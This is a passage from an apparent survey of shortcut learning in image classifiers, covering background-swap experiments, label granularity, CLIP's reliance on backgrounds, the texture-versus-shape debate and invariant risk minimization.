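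In a binary task, collapse leaves a single dimension that carries the label, but it doesn't determine how the network computes that label. A network could use the background to classify typical photographs and memorise the exceptions. If it fits every training example, those examples can collapse just as they would in a network that uses shape, but a new photograph of a cow on sand may end up near the camels.

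Collapse in the encoder's final output also does not imply that earlier layers have only one dimension. They may represent shape, background and much else that later layers discard. Even the final output may keep more than one dimension for new photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues made their Waterbirds network accurate on all four groups by refitting only its last layer. If the encoder had placed all new photographs on one line, the new layer could only have moved the cut-off between the two categories. That would have improved accuracy on waterbirds on land but reduced it on landbirds on water, so the network's accuracy on both suggests that the encoder had kept other information.

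Training on more categories therefore leaves more dimensions in the collapsed output. These could preserve a core feature that a binary task would discard, but they could equally preserve more incidental features. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data accompanied worse results on test data or new tasks, so collapse is not a sign that a network has learned the intended concept.

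### When two networks must match

Other theorems compare networks with each other rather than with the latent variables. As Ahuja and colleagues report, Roeder and colleagues (2020) proved that networks with different random starting weights learn representations related by a linear transformation when there are at least as many categories as latent variables. Yamins and Nayebi go further in their formal version of the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

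They measure a task's difficulty by the number of units a layer must use to solve it. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input is positive for some examples and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. A unit whose input never changes sign does only what a linear calculation could do. For layer ℓ and a permitted loss ε, the difficulty m_ℓ(ε) is the smallest number of used units in that layer among all networks of the given design whose loss on the task is at most ε.

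Yamins and Nayebi call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear transformation plus a constant turns one network's activity into the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units match one to one, apart from scaling. Suppose that two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers and satisfy some technical conditions on their used units. If the first network solves the task to within ε and has d_ℓ units in the earlier of these layers, the share of those units with a match in the other network is at least

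m_ℓ(ε) / d_ℓ.

If the task requires 400 used units in a layer of 500, at least 80% of them must match.

A second theorem concerns minimal networks, which have no redundant units within a layer. If two such networks are weakly aligned at their final layer, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers. The proof works backwards, using the alignment at each layer to establish alignment at the layer before. The theorem allows exceptions, but they make up a zero share of all possible weight settings.

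Real networks match only approximately, so there is also a version with a margin of error. The share of units in layer r that match with accuracy θ is at least

1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d_r),

where e is the mismatch at the final layer, d_r is the number of units in layer r, and L is the most that the mismatch can grow on the way back to that layer. Suppose that e = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and d_r = 2,048. If the mismatch can double at each of five layers, L is 32 and the guaranteed share is 50%. If it can triple, L is 243 and the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

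This second theorem requires the network to be minimal, and nobody has established that real networks are. Yamins and Nayebi argue that networks with many more weights than they need may still use most of the units in each layer, but they say this needs testing. Training might also tend to produce the exceptional settings of the weights, though Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect that and leave the question open.

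Neither theorem requires the networks to use the intended concept. If a background rule needs only two used units in a layer to reach the permitted loss, the difficulty m_ℓ(ε) is at most 2, even if a shape rule would need 50. A task with an easy shortcut therefore counts as easy, and adding categories raises the difficulty only if the new task forces the layer to use more units. A network that relies on the background can also be minimal, because minimality rules out redundant units but allows incidental features. Two such networks may match because they rely on the same shortcut.

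Yamins and Nayebi repeat the advice to experiment with hard, realistic tasks, but their theorems don't prove that such tasks prevent shortcuts.

Even networks that match perfectly might differ on other inputs, because the definitions compare them only on a given set. If every cow in that set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a unit that detects cow shapes and a unit that detects grass can respond identically to every picture. A network that uses shape could then match one that uses the background, unit for unit, even though the two would respond differently to a cow in the desert.

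## Experiments that changed the number of categories

The theorems leave open whether a network that learns more categories relies less on shortcuts. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in an appendix to *Noise or Signal*, a study of how image classifiers use backgrounds. They varied the number of categories, kept the photographs the same, and measured how much the network used a known incidental feature.

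### Swapping the backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues grouped 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into nine broad ones: dogs, other carnivores, primates, birds, reptiles, fish, insects, vehicles and musical instruments. They then cut the object out of each test photograph and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In one set, the new background came from the same broad category, so a bird appeared against another bird's surroundings. In a second set, it came from a broad category chosen at random.

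The background gap is a network's accuracy on the first set minus its accuracy on the second. Both sets have rough edges and traces of the old background from cutting and pasting. Comparing the second set with untouched photographs, which lack these flaws, would exaggerate the effect.

Networks trained on the nine broad categories had gaps of 13 to 22 percentage points, and networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on the nine categories with one trained on all of ImageNet.

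| Test pictures | Trained on nine categories | Trained on 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background from the same category | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Background from a random category | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background gap | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Background only, object removed | 43.6% | 17.8% |

By this measure, the network with 1,000 categories relied less on the background. But both networks got about 76% of the pictures right when the object was in the wrong surroundings. The 1,000-category network had a smaller gap mainly because a suitable background helped it less.

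The last row also suggests that it had learned less about backgrounds. However, a network with 1,000 possible labels can output one outside the nine broad categories, which may have lowered its score on such odd pictures.

The two networks differed in more than the number of categories. ImageNet training used finer labels for the same kinds of object, about seven times as many photographs, and 630 categories of other things. Any of these differences could have reduced the gap.

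### The same photographs with finer labels

To test the effect of finer labels, Xiao and colleagues chose 16 ImageNet categories from each of the nine broad groups, 144 in total. They trained networks on the same photographs with all 144 labels, then with the labels merged into 72, 36, 18 and 9.

Their hypothesis resembled Jensen and Altschul's argument. Because different kinds of bird have similar surroundings, a network that has to tell them apart should rely more on the birds themselves. With 144 categories, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. The finer labels also lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

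Changing the amount of data made even less difference. The gap was almost the same for the largest training set as for the smallest, although the largest had 16 times as many photographs. In the main text, Xiao and colleagues say they found no evidence that finer labels or more data explain why ImageNet networks have a smaller gap, but the appendix reports slight improvements. The two copies of ResNet-50 differed by 8.3 points, so finer labels might account for about a quarter of that difference.

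The experiment showed that splitting nine categories into 144 has little effect on the use of backgrounds. It did not separately test the 630 other categories and their photographs, so it does not show whether adding new kinds of object has an effect.

Breaking the correlation between background and label worked much better. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose backgrounds came from random categories. Compared with a network trained on the original photographs, its accuracy was 17.3 points higher on test pictures with random backgrounds and 22.3 points higher on pictures where each object had a background from one particular wrong category. On pictures showing only the background, this network scored about 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing.

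This network still had only nine categories. It was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is useful evidence. The method also required someone to suspect beforehand that the network was relying on the background.

### Why finer labels leave the background useful

A formula in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) suggests why finer labels had so little effect. Suppose a network assigns probabilities to fine categories, and the probability of a broad category is the sum of these. The training loss for the fine labels then splits exactly into two parts:

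loss on fine labels = loss on broad labels + loss within the broad category.

A dataset might contain equal numbers of four animals: cows and sheep, which always stand on grass, and gazelles and camels, which always stand on sand. Guessing among the four gives a loss of log 4, or 1.386. Half of this (0.693) comes from not knowing which pair the animal belongs to, and half from not knowing which member of the pair it is.

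A network that detects the background removes the first half, which lowers the loss by 0.693. It would lower the loss by the same amount in a binary task with only the two broad labels. Training on four labels therefore rewards the network for using the background as much as training on two does.

Grass doesn't distinguish cows from sheep, so the second half of the loss continues to train the network to recognise the animals' appearance after it has learned the background. This could counteract gradient starvation, because some features that distinguish a cow from a sheep also distinguish it from a camel. But the loss doesn't penalise the network for using the background, so the network can learn the animals' appearance and still use the shortcut. This is consistent with the small reduction that Xiao and colleagues found, though they did not test this explanation.

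### Better accuracy without fewer shortcuts

Several other studies trained networks on finer labels and tested them on broad ones, but measured only accuracy. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, used the same photographs with both sets of labels. To score a network trained on fine labels, they converted each answer to the broad category that contained it.

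| Task | Broad categories | Fine categories | Accuracy after broad training | Accuracy after fine training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or vehicles | 2 | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| Dogs or cats | 2 | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| Fruit or vegetables | 2 | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |
| Groups of animals | 10 | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| Groups of animals, plants and objects | 20 | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |

Finer labels helped in all three binary tasks. In each, a network trained on 40% of the photographs with fine labels beat one trained on all of them with broad labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benefit shrinks when there are already many broad categories, which would explain why it disappeared in the last row.

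Each comparison used the same photographs, but the task with finer categories was harder and its labels carried more information. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images, so the tests can't show why accuracy improved. The network could have improved by learning more about the shape of cats, or by learning that Persian cats often sit on sofas.

Pirovano and colleagues found that training on finer labels doesn't always improve accuracy. They divided eight categories of images into two groups of four and trained small networks on either the eight category labels or the two group labels. The networks trained on eight labels classified the two groups better when there were few training images, but worse when there were many. With many images, they also made more mistakes on the training images, which suggests that the extra distinctions made the task too hard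 for them to learn well.

The result also depended on how the researchers grouped the categories. To tell animals from vehicles, a network might need only to detect wheels or paws, so it wouldn't have to learn the difference between cats and dogs. It would have to learn that difference if the groups were "cats and trucks" and "dogs and cars". Pirovano and colleagues use the term "boundary redundancy" for how much the fine labels make a network learn that the two-group task doesn't require. Fine labels helped most when this redundancy was low.

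One experiment used points on eight concentric circles, with alternate circles belonging to groups A and B. When each circle had its own fine label, telling the circles apart required the same boundaries as the broad task of telling A from B, and training on fine labels never reduced accuracy. When the researchers mixed several fine labels within each circle, the advantage of training on them shrank and was more likely to disappear as the dataset grew.

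This is discouraging for teaching an ordinary concept, because ordinary concepts usually group similar things. Chen and colleagues did find a benefit for animals against vehicles, but their network had 11 million parameters, far more than the small networks that Pirovano and colleagues mostly used. Size alone may not explain the disagreement. In the small networks, fine labels became more useful as the number of parameters grew relative to the number of images, but this trend reversed with AlexNet, a larger network.

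Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* that fine labels can help in a simplified model. Each image in the model has patches showing a feature common to its broad category, such as the shape of a cat's ears, and other patches showing a feature of its subcategory, such as a particular kind of fur. The remaining patches are noise.

A network trained on broad labels learns only the common features well, because the subcategory features are rarer and have less influence on training. A network trained on fine labels learns both kinds of feature, since the common features can't separate subcategories. Both networks do well on ordinary images, but only the one trained on fine labels reaches an error rate close to zero on hard images that lack the common features.

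If the common feature is grass, this theorem implies that fine labels would help a network recognise a cow in a close-up without grass. It does not cover a cow on sand, because the theorem's hard images contain at most a faint trace of the other category's common feature, whereas a photo of a cow on sand shows that feature, the sand, at full strength. The theory also assumes almost no distribution shift between the two datasets. It shows that fine labels can give a network additional features to use, but not that the network will rely on them instead of a shortcut.

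Reducing the use of shortcuts can also reduce accuracy. In the background experiments, finer labels and randomised backgrounds both reduced the gap but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### The number of categories in pre-training

Researchers often train a network on a large general dataset (pre-training) before training it further on the task of interest (fine-tuning). Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the number of categories in pre-training. They fine-tuned every network to identify 182 animal species in photographs from motion-triggered cameras, and tested it at both familiar and new camera locations.

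Effective robustness measures how much better a network does at new locations than its performance at familiar ones would predict. If networks that score 60 at familiar locations typically score 40 at new ones, a network that scores 60 and 45 has an effective robustness of 5 points. The measure prevents a network from seeming more robust just because it is better at the task overall.

In one experiment, the researchers kept all the ImageNet photographs and merged their labels:

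| Pre-training labels | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest |
| 232 | Slightly lower |
| 85 or 37 | About the same as with 232 |
| 17 | Noticeably lower again |
| 5 | Still well above no pre-training |

They found a similar decline when they merged the 5,089 species labels in iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, into 13. So more detailed labels helped, but most of the detail was unnecessary. Pre-training with even a few broad labels was much better than training from scratch.

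Merging labels makes the task easier and the labels less informative, but keeps the same photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed which photographs the network saw. They fixed the total at 60,000 and varied the number of categories, so that having more categories meant having fewer photographs of each. Having four times as many categories gave the same robustness as having four times as many photographs per category. They found the same with 300,000 photographs.

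These results help in judging whether the 630 extra categories helped the ImageNet networks of Xiao and colleagues. If new kinds of object were especially valuable, a network should have benefited from seeing more of them in the same number of photographs, but the amount of data mattered more. Robustness fell as the researchers removed photographs, and pre-training on only 5,000 photographs was about as good as no pre-training.

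Even the kind of category made little difference. Networks pre-trained only on ImageNet's objects were about as robust as those pre-trained only on its animals, although the final task was to identify animals. This suggests that the networks benefited from learning generally useful visual features in pre-training and did not need to learn better concepts of animals.

The evidence about shortcuts is still indirect, because lighting and camera type also differ between locations. Every network learned the same 182 species in its final task, so the study can't show what would happen if that task had only two categories.

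### Categories, examples and a preference for shape

In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) varied the number of categories and the number of examples per category separately. They asked how much training a network needs before it prefers shape to colour and texture when it judges new objects.

Feinman and Lake trained the network on objects that each had a shape, a colour and a texture. Shape determined the label, while colour and texture varied at random. They then showed the network an unfamiliar object and three others, one matching its shape, one its colour and one its texture. They defined the network's choice as the object whose activity in the last hidden layer was most similar to the unfamiliar object's. A network with no preference would choose the shape match about a third of the time, and they counted 70% as a substantial preference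 for shape.

| Network | Categories | Examples of each | Total objects | Shape choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, given lists of features | 2 | 6 | 12 | 71% |
| Simple, given lists of features | 4 | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| Convolutional, given images | 4 | 12 | 48 | 70% |
| Convolutional, given images | 8 | 6 | 48 | 75% |
| Convolutional, given images | 32 | 3 | 96 | 74% |

Two categories were enough for the simple network to develop a preference for shape. When the total number of objects was the same, networks trained on more categories had a somewhat stronger preference for shape, which supports Jensen and Altschul. But the number of colours and textures rose with the number of categories, so these networks also saw more variety.

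More categories can also help by making accidental shortcuts less likely. Suppose there are two categories with two examples each, and two colours, each used twice. If the colours are shuffled at random, they have a 1 in 3 chance of matching the categories perfectly. With four categories and four colours, still with two examples of each, the chance is about 1 in 100. Adding examples also makes such coincidences less likely: with two categories and six examples of each, the chance is about 1 in 500.

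Feinman and Lake generated their data with colour unrelated to category, so their networks could not have learned a lasting colour shortcut from a large training set. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether training on more categories overcomes such a shortcut.

The networks also learned to prefer colour when colour determined the labels, and they needed less data to do so. Their preference came from which feature the labels consistently followed, not from a general tendency to discover what objects are.

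A network trained on about 1,000 ImageNet categories, with roughly 1,200 images of each, chose shape over colour 68% of the time in an earlier study that Feinman and Lake cite. Their convolutional network reached 75% with 48 images. The tests were not identical, but the comparison suggests that training data in which only shape predicts the label can be worth far more than additional categories. (Training on 1,000 categories doesn't guarantee a preference for shape over texture either, as later experiments found.)

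### Adding tasks instead of categories

In a related comparison, Park trained networks on geometric questions about cities, varying the number of tasks while keeping the cities the same. Networks trained on two or three tasks were more similar to one another than single-task networks were. Better performance alone doesn't explain this, because most of the single-task networks were already highly accurate.

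Adding a second task could also make a difficult one learnable. Networks trained only to judge whether two line segments between cities cross failed to learn the task, but they succeeded when Park paired it with any of the other six. He suggests that the networks learned where the cities were from the other task and could then use those locations to judge whether the segments crossed.

Adding a task could hurt performance too. Park also taught his seven-task network about the invented cities using questions from two tasks at a time. He expected its performance on each of the seven tasks to be as good as after training on whichever of the two worked better alone. When one of the two was estimating distance, the network often did worse. In those cases it tended to represent the new cities separately from the existing map, and estimates of their positions from its internal activity had errors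 nearly ten times as large as after training without the distance task.

Park's experiment used small networks of a single design and had no deliberately added shortcut, so it shows how tasks interact but not whether training on more tasks would stop a network from using backgrounds.

### Models trained on captions

Some image models learn from captions instead of a fixed list of categories. The best-known is OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, learning to match each image with its own text. Its training therefore covered an open-ended range of categories. To classify a photograph, a user supplies category names, and CLIP chooses the one that fits it best.

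Captions often mention the surroundings, so recognising snow helps CLIP match "a polar bear on the snow" with the right photograph. CLIP could therefore learn to rely on backgrounds, though it should rarely do so if the number of categories were decisive. CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers in its amount of training data and often in its size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of more categories.

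CLIP can still rely on the background when the user gives it just two choices. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) describes a test in which CLIP had to classify photographs as crabs or spiders. For spiders on a beach, CLIP's accuracy was only about 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

CLIP was also less accurate on the Waterbirds dataset when the background did not match the type of bird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water.

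*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test called CounterAnimal. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each in common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP models with different designs and training data all did worse in the less common surroundings. The same backgrounds had only a limited influence on networks trained on ImageNet.

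This doesn't show that 1,000 fixed categories prevent shortcuts better than captions do. The blog post *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025) explains that the common group uses backgrounds on which CLIP answers correctly, and the other group uses backgrounds on which it is likely to fail. A test built around one model's failures tends to make that model look worse than others. Wang and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier tests, which may have made CLIP look better than it was because their designers chose images using networks trained on ImageNet.

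Choosing photographs that CLIP gets wrong can also select ones that are difficult for reasons other than the background, such as a small or partly hidden animal. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out the objects in each photograph and placing them on plain grey. The difference in CLIP's accuracy between the two groups of photographs fell from 15.0 points to 8.8, so the background may account for about two-fifths of it.

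The 8.8-point figure comes from a version of the method that chose which cut-out object to classify without knowing the right answer. Another version used the cut-out that gave the correct category the highest probability, and the difference on CounterAnimal was then nearly the same, at 8.5 points. The two versions differed much more on Waterbirds, where Rubinstein and colleagues report that removing the background raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 86.8% without the right answer and to 96.0% with it. A perfect way of finding the bird might reach 96.0%, but even then the figure may be too optimistic, because the method could select any part of the picture that happened to favour the correct label.

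Larger models seem to rely less on incidental features. Wang and colleagues found that both larger models and better training data helped on CounterAnimal. *From What to How* (2025) reports a similar benefit from size. It uses ImageNet categories and images that contain something associated with a category but no member of the category. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at distinguishing these images from real examples, but worse at handling ambiguous names, such as "crane", and misleading text within images.

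Fine-tuning CLIP for a narrower task can bring back shortcut learning. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal photographs to build binary tasks with pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens. In training, each animal appears in only one kind of surroundings, such as one on snow and the other on grass. The background therefore predicts the training labels as well as the animal does, regardless of how many categories appeared in the captions CLIP was trained on. The test includes photographs with the pairing reversed.

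## Varied examples and other constraints on the learner

A trainer who suspects that a classifier will use the background can add training photographs of each animal in the other's usual surroundings. This differs from adding categories and from collecting more varied photographs of each animal, although a request for "more diverse data" could mean any of the three.

Suppose a training set has 100 cows on grass and 100 camels on sand. The table shows how different changes affect a rule that tells cows from camels by background alone.

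| Change to the training set | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Add 100 sheep on grass and 100 goats on sand | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Use more breeds, ages, poses and camera angles | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Vary the background of the cows only | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 75% |
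| Add 20 cows on sand and 20 camels on grass | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 83% |
| Vary the background equally in both categories | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Training on more breeds and poses may help a classifier recognise unusual animals, but it can still tell every cow from every camel by the background. Varying only the cows' backgrounds isn't enough either, because every animal on grass is still a cow. Classifying by background is no better than chance only when the background varies independently of the label, as it did when Xiao and colleagues trained on randomised backgrounds.

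Giving a few exceptions more weight in training can have the same effect, but someone has to identify them first. If each of the 40 added photographs counts five times, all four combinations have equal weight and the background carries no information about the class.

Variety within a category can also weaken a shortcut without making it less predictive. If the cows stand on meadows, lawns and hillsides, a network has to learn several kinds of scenery to use the background, so the background is less available.

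### Texture against shape

The best-known attempt to break a correlation in training data concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, from 16 everyday categories. People and networks then classified the images, and the researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

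People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers. AlexNet did so in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. All four networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so training on many categories did not give them a preference for shape.

One reason may be that texture is enough to identify so many of those categories. The researchers tested a network that processed images only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant parts of an object to each other. The right category was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

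Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the 1,000 categories and the number of photographs the same, but texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these pictures, the small-patch network reached only 10.0% accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on them also raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%.

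Training on the repainted pictures also made the network more robust to almost every distortion the researchers tried, except blur. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, counting only its first answer, fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones avoided this loss, giving an accuracy of 76.7%.

### Did the networks really prefer texture?

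Later researchers have questioned the cue-conflict test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which gives it an advantage over the shape. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

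Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time instead of putting two features in conflict. They smoothed away texture, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a coarse grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and shuffling a fine one also disrupts its parts. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid |
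|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

They conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. But the comparison is uneven, because by their own measurements a typical smoothing filter left about half of a picture's texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. The 80% in the table may therefore understate how much ResNet-50 used texture.

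The two versions of ResNet-50 had the same design, but the modern training procedure made the network much less dependent on local shape. Burgert and colleagues found that networks of this design also relied on different features depending on the subject of the training images. Colour was especially important for most medical datasets, while networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture. Texture may be part of the intended concept in satellite images, since a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline.

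Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how the original test counts answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second makes far more use of both. When ImageNet-trained networks could choose from all their categories, they recognised the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, and most of their answers matched neither.

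Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for shape and texture, which people found much easier to recognise than the old images. They scored each network by how high it ranked the right category. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. This doesn't quite overturn the original finding, because the new test measures how well a network can use each feature alone, whereas the old one measures which feature it follows when the two disagree. A network could use both equally well and still follow texture when they conflict.

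Even training on repainted pictures may have achieved less than it seemed to. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

### How newer models score

How often networks choose shape over texture depends on both the test and the training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report that networks typically base 20% to 40% of their choices on shape in the original cue-conflict images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks mostly followed texture on smaller cue-conflict images, and that guiding training with language made them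 follow shape more. On the rebuilt test of Kim and colleagues, versions of two large pre-trained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, all chose shape more often than texture.

Lu and colleagues increased the share of shape choices without repainting any images. They imitated the development of human sight from birth to the age of 25 by training a network first on blurred pictures with little colour and only the strongest contrasts, then on increasingly detailed ones. Ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories produced 34% shape choices. Developmental training produced 90% when tuned for shape, which is within the human range, and 70% when tuned for accuracy. The version tuned for accuracy was also slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the network with ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%).

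The limit on contrast had the largest effect. In a separate set of comparisons, it produced 73% shape choices on its own, compared with 41% for blur alone. The order of training also helped, since networks that received the same kinds of degraded pictures in random order made fewer shape choices.

Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose parts together formed an abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of pictures, a network trained on repainted photographs in 14.3%, and their own network in 36.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general-purpose models that have since been replaced, scored 15.2% and 21.2%. So a network can learn to ignore texture in cue-conflict images without becoming good at recognising shapes in general. Breaking one correlation rules out one shortcut, but doesn't determine what the network uses instead.

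### True and false statements

The variety that training examples lack may be hard to anticipate. For example, researchers have trained linear probes on a language model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes failed on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

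A calculation shows how this can happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose one part of the model's activity follows t and another follows t × p. In affirmative statements the two are equal, so a probe can use either. If it gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, its output for a true affirmative statement is 1 + 2 = 3, which correctly means "true". For a true negated statement, its output is 1 − 2 = −1, which incorrectly means "false".

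Negated statements expose the problem, because t and t × p have opposite signs on them and only t still matches the label. Adding more affirmative statements would not expose it, whatever their topics. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) described two directions of this kind in the activity of language models. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements could separate true from false in both, even though the task was still binary.

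### Several shortcuts at once

Breaking a correlation is harder when the data contain more than one shortcut. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with the nine broad ImageNet categories that Xiao and colleagues had used. They trained networks on pictures of objects alone, and on versions in which the background, a watermark or both also indicated the category. They varied the watermarks' font, size and position to make them more realistic. In the test pictures, the background, the watermark or both came from random categories.

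Networks trained on objects alone did well overall. Those trained with informative backgrounds did worst, and those trained with informative watermarks did better. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the background a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one. This fits the findings about availability, since a background usually fills much more of a picture than a watermark.

Networks trained with both shortcuts scored between the two, which suggests that the watermark made them rely less on the background. A trainer who noticed only the watermark and removed it could therefore make the classifier rely more on the background and so perform worse. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing one shortcut similarly amplified others.

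Their own method, MiMu, doesn't require anyone to name the shortcuts. It has two stages:

1. A first network trains with an extra penalty on confident wrong answers, because networks that use shortcuts tend to be overconfident.
2. A second network of the same design learns from the labels and from the first network's answers. During training, the method hides random parts of what the second network attends to, so that it can't depend on one fixed region. It also pulls the remaining attention towards the first network's pattern.

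Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy improved on shifted data in language and image tasks and held steady on ordinary test data. Hiding random regions should work best against a shortcut that occupies a small area, such as a watermark, because a background can remain visible outside the hidden regions. The second stage also depends on how well the first network avoided the shortcut.

### Learning from several environments

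A trainer may not know which feature is the shortcut, but may have data from several sources in which the shortcut's reliability differs. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cow and camel example, tries to use these differences by treating each source as a separate environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the method as looking for a representation on which the same final linear classifier is best in every environment.

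In the earlier example of two countries, 80% of cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. Suppose camels are as common as cows and stand on sand just as often. Given grass alone, the best log-odds of "cow" are log 4 = 1.39 in the first country and log 9 = 2.20 in the second, so no single weight for the background is best in both. If shape identifies the animal 95% of the time in each country, its best log-odds are log 19 = 2.94 in both, so the method should keep shape and discard the background. If the background had matched 90% of the animals in both countries, this comparison would give no reason to discard it.

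Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether such methods work in practice. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, and always tested on an environment absent from training. They gave every method the same search over training settings and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

The result depended on the choice of settings. The table gives average accuracy for ordinary training and invariant risk minimization. In the coloured digits dataset, the link between colour and label changes between environments.

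| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, invariant | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

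No specialised method beat ordinary training's overall average by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. Invariant risk minimization had a large advantage on the coloured digits, but only when they chose its settings using examples from the test environment. A trainer with such examples would already know a good deal about the shift.

This is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it may seem. In six of the seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the pictures look, such as photographs and cartoons. Only the coloured digits were designed so that a feature's link to the label changes between environments. Random changes to the pictures' cropping and colours also helped ordinary training, except in the two digit datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way to remove features, which works if the changes happen to break the correlation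 that the shortcut relies on.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that specialised methods may do badly because their added penalties make the network fit the training data less well. It proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions that fit the data as well as possible.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found similar results more recently for three methods designed to reduce shortcuts within a single training set. They tested the methods on five benchmarks and chose settings without using any knowledge of how the test data would differ from the training data. None of the methods beat ordinary training on every benchmark. One, which trains a second time with extra weight on examples that the first network got wrong, gained 4.3 points on satellite images but lost 12.5 on tissue slides.

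### Classifiers that model the whole input

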